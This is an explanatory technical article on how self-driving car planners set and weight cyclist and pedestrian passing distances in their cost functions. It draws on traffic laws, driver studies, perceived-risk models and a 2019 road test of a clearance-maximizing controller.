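# Encoding passing distance and other road-user priorities in the planning objectives of self-driving vehicles

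## How a planner chooses a path beside a cyclist

In a self-driving vehicle, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. One part of that software, the planner, chooses a trajectory, which is the path the vehicle will follow over the next few seconds and its speed at each point. Many planners generate several possible trajectories, score each one with a formula called the cost function, and choose the one with the lowest score.

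When a self-driving vehicle overtakes a cyclist, its cost function determines how much room the cyclist gets. That room is usually measured as the passing distance, which is the sideways gap between the nearest points of the vehicle, including its mirrors, and the cyclist or bicycle when they are side by side. Clearance is the more general term for the gap between the vehicle and another road user at any moment. Cyclists and pedestrians are called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them. Human drivers judge the gap to them by eye and habit, whereas someone has to define it in a self-driving vehicle's software before the vehicle sets off.

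### One planning cycle

*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a converted Toyota Prius built to drive itself at low speed among pedestrians and cyclists. The car first measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with two laser scanners on its roof. A neural network detects cars, bicycles and pedestrians in the scan, and a second routine groups anything else that sticks up from the ground. A tracker then follows each object from scan to scan and estimates its velocity.

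The software then predicts how each object will move over the next four seconds. For a cyclist, it predicts a range of likely positions rather than a single path.

The planner then draws up several trajectories, some passing the cyclist on the left, some passing on the right, and some not passing at all. An optimiser refines each one over a seven-second horizon, divided into 35 steps of 0.2 seconds, within the car's physical limits. The feasible trajectory that scores best on the planning objective goes to the controller, which works the steering and pedals. The planner repeats its part ten times a second with updated positions. Engineers call this method model predictive control. It solves an optimisation over a short horizon, carries out the first step, and then solves again.

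Other planners carry out the middle steps differently. Frenetix, a research planner described in *DualAD* (2024), generates candidates that vary in final sideways position, speed and duration, then chooses the one with the lowest weighted cost. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) samples random variations on the current plan and follows a weighted average of them, giving the most weight to those with the lowest cost.

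Path and speed also depend on each other, because the speed determines where the two road users will be side by side. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. A car and an obstacle are approaching each other, both at 10 m/s. The planner first puts the meeting point 40 m ahead and steers to the right there, then slows the car to 5 m/s for the encounter. At the lower speed the two will meet at 30 m, so the planner has to recalculate the path with the widest sideways gap at 30 m.

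### The reference case

For example, a car 2.0 m wide, including its mirrors, is about to overtake a cyclist travelling in the same direction. The car is moving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) in a lane 3.5 m wide, and the cyclist is riding at 18 km/h (5 m/s) in a marked cycle lane alongside. The end of the handlebar nearest the car's lane is directly above the line between the two lanes.

The car gains 8.9 m on the cyclist every second. If it starts 40 m behind, it draws level after about 4.5 seconds. A planner that runs ten times a second makes about 45 plans in that time.

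A 2.0 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m free on each side, so it passes the cyclist at 0.75 m. Moving away from the cyclist increases the passing distance and reduces the space on the other side by the same amount. To leave a gap of 1.0 m, the car must shift by 0.25 m. To leave 1.5 m, it must shift by 0.75 m, which puts its far side against the far lane line. Any wider gap takes the car out of its lane.

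With so little space, it matters where the passing distance is measured from and to. The Government of British Columbia's *Sharing the road safely* (2024) measures from the furthest protruding part of the vehicle, such as a mirror, to the furthest protruding part of the other road user or their equipment, such as a handlebar. The New South Wales Road Rules, in Australia, also measure sideways from the furthest part of the motor vehicle, including anything that projects from it. They count the rider, a trailer and any panniers as part of the bicycle, but not a flag or stick that a cyclist has attached to stick out sideways. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, police in Chattanooga and Austin check the distance with an ultrasonic device on the handlebar of a police bicycle.

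A planner calculates distances between simplified shapes. Fan and colleagues, for instance, compute the distance between two bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the car and the obstacle. The result matches the legally defined passing distance only if the boxes include the mirrors and the handlebar. If a mirror sticks out 0.2 m beyond the car's box, a computed gap of 0.75 m is really 0.55 m.

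Even with accurate boxes, the centred car would break the law in British Columbia. The minimum passing distance there is 1 m on roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less, and CHEK News, a broadcaster in the province, reports that only a physical barrier, not a painted cycle lane, lowers it. Planners nonetheless normally start with a path along the middle of the lane. According to *Planning component design*, the documentation for the widely used open-source driving system Autoware, the vehicle follows the centre of its lane unless another module, such as the one for obstacle avoidance, changes the path.

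### Terms and weights

A simple cost function for the reference case has four terms:

$$J = w_P P + w_A A + w_L L + w_C C$$

J is the total cost of one trajectory. The planner computes each term at every point along the trajectory and adds up the results.

- P stands for progress. It is the squared difference between the planned speed and the speed the vehicle should be doing, here 13.9 m/s.
- A stands for comfort. It is the square of the acceleration plus the square of the rate at which the steering turns, so hard braking and sudden swerves are expensive.
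- L stands for lane position. It is the squared sideways distance between the middle of the vehicle and the middle of the lane.
- C stands for clearance. It is a penalty that grows as the gap to another road user shrinks; engineers have several formulas for it.

The four factors w are weights, which set how much each term counts relative to the others and put terms with different units on a common scale. Before weighting, a car that stays behind the cyclist at 5 m/s has a progress cost of 8.9² ≈ 79 at every point, while a car that moves over by 0.75 m has a lane cost of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The weights are needed to determine which is worse. Because the terms are squared, shifting by 0.75 m, for a gap of 1.5 m, makes the lane cost nine times as high as shifting by 0.25 m, for a gap of 1.0 m.

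Engineers typically set the weights by trial and error before the vehicle goes into service and don't change them afterward, as Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note. The choice of weights can make a large difference. In *PlannerForge*, Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026) had a language model reset the cost weights of Frenetix. When both sets of weights were tested on the same 400 simulated scenarios, the success rate rose from 50.4% with the old weights to 70.2% with the new ones, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 19.0% to 8.4%. The other road users followed fixed tracks and never braked or swerved for the car, so the collision rates don't indicate how often it would collide in real traffic.

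In a planner with a written cost function, an engineer can look up the terms and weights that govern how much room the vehicle leaves a cyclist. In a learned planner, such as the Diffusion Planner that Autoware offers as an alternative to its rule-based default, a trained neural network produces the trajectory, and no line of code specifies the preferred gap. A mixed design such as *QuAD* (2024) keeps written cost terms but learns their weights.

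### What a ban on collisions leaves open

Besides costs, a planner has hard constraints, which no accepted trajectory may break, and soft constraints, which a trajectory may break at a cost. Fan and colleagues treat traffic regulations as hard constraints and the decision to yield to an obstacle, overtake it or steer around it as negotiable.

The clearance term is necessary even when "no collision" is a hard constraint. In the reference case, if C is removed from the formula and the gap only has to stay above zero, a car that holds the middle of its lane at a steady 13.9 m/s has progress, comfort and lane costs of zero. Since every term is a square, no trajectory can have a lower total cost. The planner therefore picks the centred pass, and the cyclist gets 0.75 m only because of the lane's width.

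A planner that only forbids collision assigns the same zero cost to a centred car passing a cyclist at 0.1 m in a lane 2.2 m wide and to a car passing a cyclist on a track 10 m away. A preference for more than the smallest gap that avoids contact has to be written into the objective or a constraint.

Planners that allow for uncertainty do somewhat better. De Groot and colleagues cap the probability of a collision with each road user at each time step. Because the cyclist's predicted position is a probability distribution, a pass at 0.1 m would very probably exceed any sensible cap. Their objective has terms for following the reference path, holding the speed and limiting acceleration and steering, but none for clearance, so it doesn't reward a wider gap once the collision probability is under the cap. The margin in such a design comes from uncertainty in the prediction, so a more confident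 forecast of the cyclist's path would allow the car to pass closer.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues combine the two kinds of limit. Their cost function penalizes collision probability at every level and adds a very large penalty, which the user cannot change, once the probability exceeds 0.05. A safer pass therefore scores better than a riskier one, but the penalties depend only on collision probability. If the modelled chance of contact is practically zero at both 1.0 m and 1.5 m, the two passes score the same, even if the cyclist finds the closer one frightening.

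### Who carries the risk

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly been about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which every available choice kills somebody. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, thinks this gives critics an easy target, because hardly any driver can remember such a situation. He argues that the ethical choices are in ordinary driving: where to position the car in the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian, how closely to follow. Each carries some small chance of a crash. A human driver makes these choices by instinct, while a programmer may make them years in advance, and any imbalance in the risk will eventually show up in actual crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar point, also in 2016, and that one of his examples was how to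 drive around cyclists.

In the reference case, almost every pass will end without contact, whether the car leaves the cyclist 0.75 m or 1.5 m, but the distance affects who is at risk if something goes wrong. At 0.75 m, the cyclist has little room to swerve around a pothole. At 1.5 m, the cyclist has twice as much room, but the car is close to the next lane, which shifts some of the risk to its passengers and the people in that lane. If the car waits behind the cyclist, its passengers and everyone queuing behind them lose time.

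Goodall cites a real example of such a transfer of risk, from a patent on lane positioning. A self-driving car on a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars would have slightly more, without having been asked. Goodall concedes that the public might accept this if the way the software distributes risk were transparent and coherently justified.

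bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, applies the same reasoning to cyclists: a car that reduces its distance to a cyclist raises both the probability of a collision and the damage to expect from it. It adds a point about scale. One driver's habits affect the people around that driver, whereas the same programming in many vehicles repeats the same choice wherever they go.

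The trade can also happen without anyone intending it. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a language model to adjust their planner's weights, following a short list of rules. One rule is to raise the penalty for leaving the lane centre when there are vehicles in the adjacent lane. This is sensible for the people in those vehicles, but if there is a cyclist on the other side, it also pulls the car back towards the middle of its lane, where the gap to the cyclist is 0.75 m, unless the penalty for collision risk is strong enough to keep the car further away.

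## Choosing the distances to aim for

The clearance term needs a target distance, which can come from traffic law, measurements of human drivers, cyclists' ratings of how a pass felt, or the physics of a passing car. These sources disagree, partly because they describe different things. Traffic law sets the minimum distance a driver may leave, and legislators keep it simple enough to remember. Measurements of human drivers include bad passes as well as good ones. Cyclists may rate a pass badly because it frightened them, even if the car never came close to hitting them.

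### Legal minimums

Legal minimum distances for passing cyclists cluster around 1 m and 1.5 m. Several places use both, depending on the speed limit, but the threshold varies. British Columbia's *Motor Vehicle Act Regulations* raise the minimum from 1 m to 1.5 m where the limit is above 50 km/h. In New South Wales the higher minimum applies above 60 km/h, according to the advocacy group Bicycle NSW, and TAC, the public road-injury insurer in neighbouring Victoria, gives the same figures for that state. *Detecting and Evaluating Risky Behaviors in Overtaking Scenarios for Safer Driving* (2025), a master's thesis by Cheng and Lin written with Volvo Cars, reports that France requires 1 m in towns and 1.5 m elsewhere, and lists 26 US states with a minimum of three feet (0.91 m).

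Other places set one distance for every road. Manitoba, in Canada, recently wrote 1 m into law, according to the advocacy group Bike Winnipeg. Luxembourg Police's *1.5 meter distance when overtaking a cycle* gives 1.5 m both inside and outside towns. It says drivers should abandon the overtake if they can't leave that much, and should leave more room at higher speeds.

Spain was one of two countries that changed their rules on 1 October 2026. The new text in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), keeps the existing 1.5 m requirement for both cyclists and pedestrians and adds conditions. If the road has more than one lane in the driver's direction, the driver must change lane completely. Outside towns, the driver must stay at least 20 km/h below the speed limit throughout the manoeuvre, to protect the stability and safety of the people being overtaken. A group of cyclists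 counts as a single moving unit, so a planner would have to represent it as one long obstacle. Drivers must also stay at least five metres behind a cyclist before pulling out to overtake, according to Cycling Weekly's *New rules for Spain's cyclists become law on Thursday*.

New Zealand previously had no enforceable passing distance, only a recommendation of 1 m. In February, RNZ (2026) reported a government proposal for a gap of between 1 m and 1.5 m, depending on the speed limit. By July the government had settled on 1.5 m everywhere. The government argues that one figure is clearer for drivers (National Party, *Common-sense transport rule changes confirmed*, 2026), and a Ministry of Transport paper also recommends it "for clarity and consistency". This is a good reason to simplify a rule that people have to remember while driving, but it matters little for a planner, which can calculate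 a different gap for every speed.

The wording of a passing law can matter as much as the distance it sets. The New Zealand rule covers people travelling in the same direction and lane as the driver, according to News Wire's *New NZ road rules 1.5m cyclist gap, give way to buses* (2026), an article the outlet says AI wrote. If the legal text matches that description, the rule doesn't apply to the cyclist in the reference case, who has a marked lane. A company that programmed each law literally could then let its cars pass closer wherever a painted line marks the cyclist's lane, even though the line gives the cyclist no protection.

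### What human drivers leave

Swedish law requires drivers to leave a safe distance but doesn't specify a figure, so overtakes there show what drivers choose without one. Rasch, Tarakanov and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers passing cyclists*, used four sensors on light poles to record 81 overtakes over seven days on a straight stretch of rural road with a 70 km/h limit and lanes about 3.6 m wide. The 63 westbound drivers could see about 198 m ahead and left an average of 1.70 m at an average speed of 65 km/h. The 18 eastbound drivers could see about 447 m ahead and left an average of 2.26 m at 76 km/h. The closest pass was at 0.49 m, and 37% of all passes were closer than 1.5 m.

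The authors then fitted a regression model to separate the influences on the gap:

- **Sight distance.** Every extra 100 m of visible road goes with about 0.2 m more room.
- **Oncoming traffic.** With an oncoming vehicle 50 m away, the model predicts a gap roughly 0.7 m narrower than on an empty road with 200 m of visibility. The size of this effect is uncertain.
- **Speed.** Faster drivers tended to leave more room, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for the other factors.
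- **Vehicle width.** Every extra 10 cm of car width goes with about 13 cm less room. If drivers of wider cars had simply kept the same centre line, the cyclist would have lost only 5 cm.

The effect of oncoming traffic is the most worrying for anyone who wants to copy human driving. A driver who moves closer to the cyclist to avoid an oncoming car lowers the risk of a head-on crash but raises the risk of hitting the cyclist.

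The individual measurements are rough. The sensors overestimated the width of bicycles by 0.27 m on average, which would make a gap look about 0.14 m narrower if the error was the same on both sides. The error in a car's sideways position had a standard deviation of 0.39 m. Some passes recorded below 1.5 m may therefore have been wider. The road also had a dashed edge line and, at one end, a solid centre line, and the model doesn't separate their effects. Rasch and colleagues suspect some drivers squeezed past within their own lane at the solid line. A painted cycle lane could also encourage this, because a driver with a clear lane ahead has no obvious reason to move over.

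Cheng and Lin used a much larger set of recordings from Volvo vehicles. In 1,928 overtakes, at an average speed of 34 km/h, drivers left cyclists an average of 2.05 m. But a pass counted as an overtake only if the car had first moved sideways by more than 0.5 m. Passes that didn't meet this definition, mostly because the car kept straight, were almost ten times as common. The average therefore describes drivers who made some effort to give the cyclist room.

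Laws don't guarantee that drivers leave enough room. In the Volvo recordings, 35% of overtakes in places with a minimum distance broke the rule. Cheng and Lin also cite earlier findings that 64% of drivers in Spain kept to 1.5 m, while in the Australian state of Queensland 88% kept to 1 m at lower speeds and 79% to 1.5 m at higher speeds. The 36% who didn't comply in Spain is almost identical to the 37% that Rasch and colleagues measured in Sweden, where no such rule existed, but the roads differ too much for this to prove that the Spanish law had no effect. In some countries, drivers may pass too closely partly because they don't know the rules. In Britain, where the Highway Code recommends 1.5 m, Cycling UK's *Government urged to rethink road safety four years after changes* claims that most people still don't know about the updated rules.

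A designer can use these studies to set a fixed passing distance or to imitate how people drive. The average gap across all 81 Swedish passes was 1.8 m, and a car that always left 1.8 m would meet every legal minimum above. A car that imitated the drivers would give the cyclist less room on blind bends and when there is oncoming traffic. Rasch and colleagues warn against imitation for this reason and want automated vehicles to take the cyclist's perceived safety into account.

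### What cyclists find frightening

Researchers ask cyclists to rate how risky a pass felt and compare the ratings with the measured gap and speed. In field tests, cyclists ride on real roads with a camera and a laser distance sensor on the bicycle. On test tracks, researchers control the conditions but can't safely send fast cars close to real people. Drivers may instead overtake a dummy cyclist, with a balloon in place of the oncoming vehicle. Cheng and Lin point out that participants in such experiments know they are being observed and may behave differently from usual.

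In 2022, Rasch and other colleagues used such ratings to build a statistical model of how much risk a cyclist perceives, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). With the values that Cheng and Lin reproduce, the model is:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{score}\le k)}{\Pr(\text{score}>k)} = a_k + 4.00\,d - 0.05\,v - 0.64\,f - 5.37\,o + 0.13\,T f o$$

Here d is the passing distance in metres and v is the car's speed. The value of f is 1 if the driver overtakes without slowing down first, and o is 1 if there is an oncoming vehicle; each is 0 otherwise. T is the number of seconds until the car would meet the oncoming vehicle. Each score k has its own constant, which is −3.55 for the lowest score.

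In the reference case, with no oncoming traffic and no slowing down, the model gives a 13% chance that the cyclist will choose the lowest risk score at 0.75 m. The chance rises to 29% at 1.0 m and 75% at 1.5 m, the two common legal minimums. These figures assume that the speed v is in metres per second, as the units of its coefficient imply. Elsewhere the thesis lists speed in km/h, which would give chances of only 2%, 6% and 33%. With either unit, the model predicts that a pass will feel much safer at 1.5 m than at 1.0 m.

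An oncoming vehicle nine seconds away raises a cyclist's perceived risk as much as reducing the passing distance by 1.05 m, regardless of the units used for speed. A cyclist who was comfortable with 1.5 m on an empty road would need about 2.55 m to feel the same, but human drivers tend to leave less room when a vehicle is oncoming.

The model describes a typical participant, and a nervous cyclist would need more room. The original version also allowed for differences between individuals, but Cheng and Lin had to leave these out. Fear has consequences even if nobody falls, because people who feel unsafe may give up cycling, as Rasch and colleagues note.

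### Air, wobble and room to swerve

A passing vehicle disturbs the air around the cyclist. Rasch and colleagues cite research by Gromke and Ruck (2021) linking small gaps and high speeds to a loss of stability. The pressure of moving air rises with the square of its speed, so a car passing at 80 km/h produces roughly 2.6 times as much force as it would at 50 km/h with the same gap. By the same reasoning, the Spanish requirement to slow down cuts the force by about 40% on a road with a 90 km/h limit, where the car must pass at 70 km/h or less.

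How much extra room would compensate for a higher speed depends on how quickly the force fades with distance. Suppose it is proportional to

$$F \propto \frac{v^2}{d^n}$$

where n has to come from measurements of real vehicles. If n is 2, the gap must grow in proportion to the speed, so 1.5 m at 50 km/h becomes 2.4 m at 80 km/h. If n is 3, about 2.05 m is enough. The formula also works in the other direction. With n equal to 2, a car that has only 1 m to give can produce the same force as at 1.5 m by slowing from 50 km/h to 33 km/h.

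The cyclist also needs room to wobble or steer around a pothole. The car can respond by braking, but only up to a certain point. If its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it by 5 m/s every second, the car in the reference case must react at least 12.4 m behind the cyclist to get down to the cyclist's speed in time. It covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. The gap has to absorb any sideways drift during this time, as well as while the car is alongside:

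$$y = u\left(\tau + \frac{v_r}{2a} + \frac{\ell}{v_r}\right)$$

In this formula, y is the room needed, u is the cyclist's sideways speed, τ is the braking delay, a is the deceleration, v_r is how much faster the car is going than the cyclist, and ℓ is the combined length of the car and bicycle, here 6.3 m. For a cyclist drifting at 0.5 m/s, the formula gives 1.05 m at 50 km/h and 1.3 m at 80 km/h. It gives the largest figure, almost 1.4 m, at 30 km/h, because a slow car spends nearly two seconds alongside. However, the slow car has more chance to steer away and would do less harm if it hit the cyclist.

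Cyclists need even more room beside parked cars. Luxembourg's police advise cyclists to ride a car door's width away from parked cars. A cyclist who rides closer may have to swerve if a door opens. A 0.5 m swerve towards a passing car would reduce a 1 m gap to 0.5 m and a 1.5 m gap to 1 m.

### Pedestrians

The Swedish and Volvo recordings cover only passes of cyclists, so the evidence on pedestrians here comes from law and geometry. The legal distance depends heavily on where the pedestrian is. British Columbia requires only 0.5 m for someone on a pavement, the same as for a cyclist in a physically protected lane. A car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane meets this requirement even if the pedestrian is standing at the kerb.

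But half a metre does not protect a pedestrian who steps into the road. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.6 m in the warning time that a car at 50 km/h needs to stop before reaching them, given the brakes assumed above. For a car at 30 km/h, the distance is 1.9 m. A car can rarely leave that much room beside a pavement, so slowing down is often the more practical way to protect a pedestrian who looks likely to step out.

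British Columbia's passing distances for cyclists, 1 m or 1.5 m depending on the speed limit, also apply to pedestrians on a road without a pavement; UBCM's *New vulnerable road user safety laws come into force* confirms that the rules include pedestrians. Spain requires 1.5 m and, outside towns, the lower speed. The New Zealand rule, as News Wire describes it, covers only pedestrians walking in the same direction as the traffic. Someone walking towards the car is just as exposed, so there is no reason for a planner to make that distinction.

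The closest rule for a person standing beside a parked car is a Spanish one about vehicles that have broken down or stopped for an emergency or roadworks in the driver's lane. Drivers passing them must leave at least 1.5 m and stay at least 20 km/h below the speed limit. The same margin seems sensible beside an ordinary parked car if someone is getting out or loading the boot.

### A target that changes with speed

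A single number would be either too small on fast roads or impractical on slow, narrow ones. Rasch and colleagues suggest that the minimum distance may need to vary with the speed limit, or that the law may also need to limit the overtaking speed. They advise an automated vehicle to slow down when it can't leave a wide gap. A simple target for a car passing a cyclist could be:

$$d^*(v) = 1.5 + 0.017\,\max(0,\ v-50)$$

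with d* in metres and v in km/h. It asks for 1.5 m up to 50 km/h and about 2 m at 80 km/h. The slope is a judgement: the model of perceived risk supports an increase of only 0.1 to 0.4 m over that range, while the air-force calculation supports 0.55 m or more if n is 3 or less. In the reference case, the target is 1.5 m, which satisfies all the legal minimums above and is just possible without leaving the lane.

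Larger vehicles need a larger target distance because they move more air. TAC warns bus and truck drivers that they may have to leave more than the legal minimum. But wider vehicles also have less room to move over. A bus 2.5 m wide in the reference case's lane can leave the cyclist at most 1 m without crossing the far line. The trade group Transporting New Zealand objects in NZ Truck & Driver's *Transporting New Zealand welcomes common sense changes to road user rules* that some rural roads are too narrow for wide vehicles such as tractors to leave 1.5 m.

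The car must also reach its target distance before it draws level with the cyclist. Cheng and Lin apply thresholds from research on driver warnings by Brijs and colleagues, which classify a gap below 1.5 m as dangerous once the car is less than three seconds from the cyclist. A gap below 1 m in the last two seconds counts as an "avoidable accident". About 42% of the Volvo overtakes fell into one of these two categories. In the reference case, three seconds corresponds to 27 m, so the car should have moved over by the time it is that close to the cyclist.

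The table gives candidate distances for a car. The rows on perceived risk give the distance at which a typical cyclist has an even chance of choosing the lowest score. The figures for higher speeds are the least certain because the wider Swedish average comes from only 18 passes and the estimates of perceived risk depend on how one reads the units of speed.

| Road user and basis for the target | At about 50 km/h or less | At about 65 to 80 km/h | Source |
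|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, law that varies with the speed limit | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | British Columbia, UBCM, TAC |
| Cyclist, law with one distance | 1.5 m | 1.5 m; in Spain also at least 20 km/h below the limit outside towns | Boletín Oficial del Estado, Luxembourg Police |
| Cyclist, average gap left by drivers | 2.05 m | 1.7 to 2.3 m | Cheng and Lin, Rasch and colleagues |
| Cyclist, perceived risk on an empty road | 1.2 to 1.7 m | 1.3 to 2.0 m | Calculated from values in Cheng and Lin |
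| Cyclist, perceived risk with an oncoming vehicle nine seconds away | 2.3 to 2.7 m | 2.4 to 3.1 m | Calculated from values in Cheng and Lin |
| Cyclist drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s | 1.05 m at 50 km/h; 1.4 m at 30 km/h | 1.3 m | Drift formula above |
| Pedestrian on a pavement | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | British Columbia |
| Pedestrian walking in the road | 1.0 to 1.5 m | 1.5 m | British Columbia, UBCM, Boletín Oficial del Estado |
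| Person beside a stopped vehicle | 1.5 m | 1.5 m, at least 20 km/h below the limit | Adapted from Boletín Oficial del Estado |

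## Writing the clearance term and setting its weight

A target of 1.5 m satisfies the passing laws in the reference case, but a planner can use it only through a formula that penalizes narrower gaps. Because the lane-position term favors a narrower gap, the planner balances the two terms and leaves the cyclist less than 1.5 m.

### Why the car stops short

The effect is easy to calculate for a cost function with only two terms. Let d₀ be the gap when the car is in the middle of its lane, here 0.75 m, and let e be the distance the car moves away from the cyclist. The gap is then d = d₀ + e. With a target D, a weight q for lane position and a weight w for clearance, the cost is:

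$$J(e) = q\,e^2 + w\,\max(0,\ D-d_0-e)^2$$

Because both terms are squares, the first few centimetres away from the lane centre cost almost nothing and save a lot of clearance cost. As the car nears the target, the saving shrinks and every further centimetre costs more. The total is lowest where the two effects balance:

$$q\,e = w\,(D-d_0-e)$$

Solving for e and adding d₀ gives the gap the cyclist gets:

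$$d_{\text{eq}} = d_0 + (D-d_0)\,\frac{w}{q+w}$$

With a target of 1.5 m and equal weights, the car leaves 1.13 m, halfway between the centred position and the target. It leaves 1.35 m if the clearance weight w is 4q, 1.43 m if w is 9q, and still only 1.49 m if w is 99q. The fraction w/(q + w) is always less than one, so no finite weight reaches the target.

An engineer can also calculate the weight from the desired gap. For example, a gap of 1.45 m requires w = 14q. Another option is to keep w at 4q and raise D to 1.69 m, which produces a gap of 1.5 m in the reference case. The same settings produce different gaps on other roads. The gap is 1.59 m if the centred car would leave 1.2 m, and 1.43 m if it would leave only 0.4 m.

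A linear penalty on the shortfall, w·max(0, D − d), moves the car out to the full 1.5 m if w is above 1.5q, because each extra centimetre of gap up to that distance reduces the penalty by the same amount. However, this also means that the penalty pushes the car away no more strongly at 0.3 m than at 1.4 m.

A high weight also makes the car more sensitive to measurement errors. If the cyclist's measured position jumps by 10 cm, the car's planned position moves by 5 cm when w equals q and by 9 cm when w is 9q. The comfort term smooths out some of this movement, but it also slows justified corrections.

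In practice the gap may be even smaller than the formula predicts, because a planner sums each term over the whole trajectory. The car in the reference case is alongside the cyclist for only 0.7 seconds but must stay away from the lane centre for longer. Suppose it holds its sideways position for three seconds and the clearance term applies only while the two are side by side. The lane term then applies at about four times as many trajectory points as the clearance term, and a weight of 9q produces a gap of 1.26 m instead of 1.43 m.

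### Shapes of the penalty

Engineers use several formulas for the clearance cost. A formula affects the car's path through its slope, which is how much the cost falls when the planner leaves a little more room. The table compares this slope for four common formulas, with each column scaled so that the slope is 1 at a gap of 1.0 m. The exponential shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every metre, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 1.0 m and a steepness of 4 per metre.

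| Gap | Squared shortfall, target 1.5 m | Inverse distance | Exponential | Squared sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 2.5 | 16 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 m | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 m | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.003 |

The squared shortfall is the only one of the four with a definite target, 1.5 m. A cyclist farther away than that has no effect on the car.

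An inverse-distance cost, w/d, becomes very large just before contact, so it strongly deters very close passes. But it keeps pushing the car away however wide the gap already is. In the reference case, a weight of 3.4q gives a gap of 1.5 m, and a weight of 10q gives 2.0 m, with the car half a metre outside its lane. On a wider road where the centred car would leave 1.5 m anyway, the 3.4q setting unnecessarily moves it another 0.45 m away.

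Best, Narang and colleagues, in *AutonoVi*, use an exponential cost. For each neighbouring road user, their planner adds

$$C_{\text{type}}\; e^{-\lVert p_n-p_e\rVert}$$

where the exponent is the distance between the positions of the road user and the car. The constant is larger for pedestrians and bicycles than for vehicles, so the car leaves them more room. Distance in this formula runs from the car's centre of mass rather than its side, which means that a cyclist beside the front bumper counts as further away than one beside the doors, even at the same sideways gap.

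The lane term in *AutonoVi* is the squared distance from the lane centre, but once a path crosses into the next lane, the planner measures from the centre of that lane. The planner therefore penalises a full lane change only once, and the lane term does not then push the car back towards the cyclist. *AutonoVi* reports that a simulated car safely passed a bicycle on a four-lane road, with and without a vehicle in the next lane, but gives no passing distances.

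A sigmoid rises from zero to a maximum and levels off at both ends. *On Maximizing Lateral Clearance of an Autonomous Vehicle in Urban Environments* (Seccamonte, Kabzan and Frazzoli, 2019) uses one to limit the benefit of extra room, because beyond some distance more clearance no longer gives anyone useful time to react. The levelling off at short range is a drawback when the car would pass very close. With the values from the table and a weight of q, a squared sigmoid leaves about 1.1 m in the reference case, much like a squared shortfall of equal weight. But if the centred car would pass at only 0.1 m, the squared shortfall moves it out to 0.8 m and the squared sigmoid only to about 0.3 m. A sigmoid therefore needs a separate limit that rules out dangerously close paths.

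### The 2019 road test

Seccamonte and colleagues worked with a Renault Zoe operated by nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. In their software, a planner decides on the manoeuvre, such as whether to overtake or stop, and supplies a reference path with a "tube" around it. The tube is a region that is free of collisions and complies with the traffic rules. A steering controller then uses model predictive control to choose the exact path within the tube, while another module sets the speed.

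The ordinary version of the controller only follows the reference. It penalises the squared sideways error, errors in heading and curvature, and rapid steering. For the extended version, the authors added a variable s that represents the safety achieved at each time step, and a cost for falling short of a fixed target:

$$J_{\text{bias}} = \sum_k (s_k - s_{\text{target}})^2$$

The optimiser may choose s, but a constraint prevents it from claiming more safety than the gap supports. With an object on the right, the constraint is:

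$$s \le f_s(d_r) + s_{r,\text{lon}}, \qquad f_s(d) = \frac{s_{\text{target}}}{1+e^{-a(d-b)}}$$

Here d_r is the sideways gap to the object, a sets the steepness of the sigmoid and b sets its midpoint. The second term, s_{r,lon}, grows with the distance along the road, so that an object far ahead doesn't make the car swerve early. To raise s near an object, the optimiser has to move the car away from it. The full objective is the ordinary tracking cost plus α times J_bias, where the weight α sets how far the car may stray from its reference to gain room.

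The sides of the tube are soft constraints, with a linear and a squared penalty for crossing them, so that the optimisation always has a solution. The tube narrows as the car approaches an intersection, where lane boundaries are less clear and other drivers cut corners. When several road users are nearby, the controller uses only the one on each side that limits s the most, and it selects these again for every predicted time step. The paper also proposes a separate function f_s for each class of road user, such as cars or pedestrians, but reports no test of this.

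In their main comparison, the car drove between two pedestrians standing on either side of the lane. The ordinary controller followed its reference and came within about 1.0 m of a pedestrian. The extended one steered an S-shaped path, away from one pedestrian and then the other, and came no closer than about 1.4 m. Yaw rate and acceleration were about the same, so the extra 40% of room didn't make the ride less comfortable. However, this is a single demonstration with each controller, and the size of the gain depends on a, b and α, which the authors tuned in simulation and then checked or refined on the real car.

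The paper also reports tests on public roads in Boston and Singapore, which measured the sideways distance each time the car was level with a pedestrian, cyclist or another car. The histograms show larger gaps with the extended controller in many cases. The paper doesn't separate the three groups or say whether the two controllers met similar traffic, so readers can't tell from it how much room cyclists gained.

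The additional calculations took very little time. The authors tested two solvers, with 60 steps of 0.05 seconds each:

| Solver | Average, ordinary | Average, extended | Longest, ordinary | Longest, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary solver | 2.1 ms | 2.3 ms | 3.7 ms | 5.4 ms |
| ACADO with qpOASES | 1.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 3.9 ms | 5.0 ms |

Even the slowest solution used only about a ninth of the 50 ms available. Horizons of 70 or 80 steps brought no particular benefit in their tests. For the reference case, though, a three-second horizon is short. The moment when the car draws level with the cyclist enters the horizon only 27 m before it happens, and by then the car should already have moved over. The controller can start moving over earlier only if s_{r,lon} is shaped to count a cyclist who is still well ahead.

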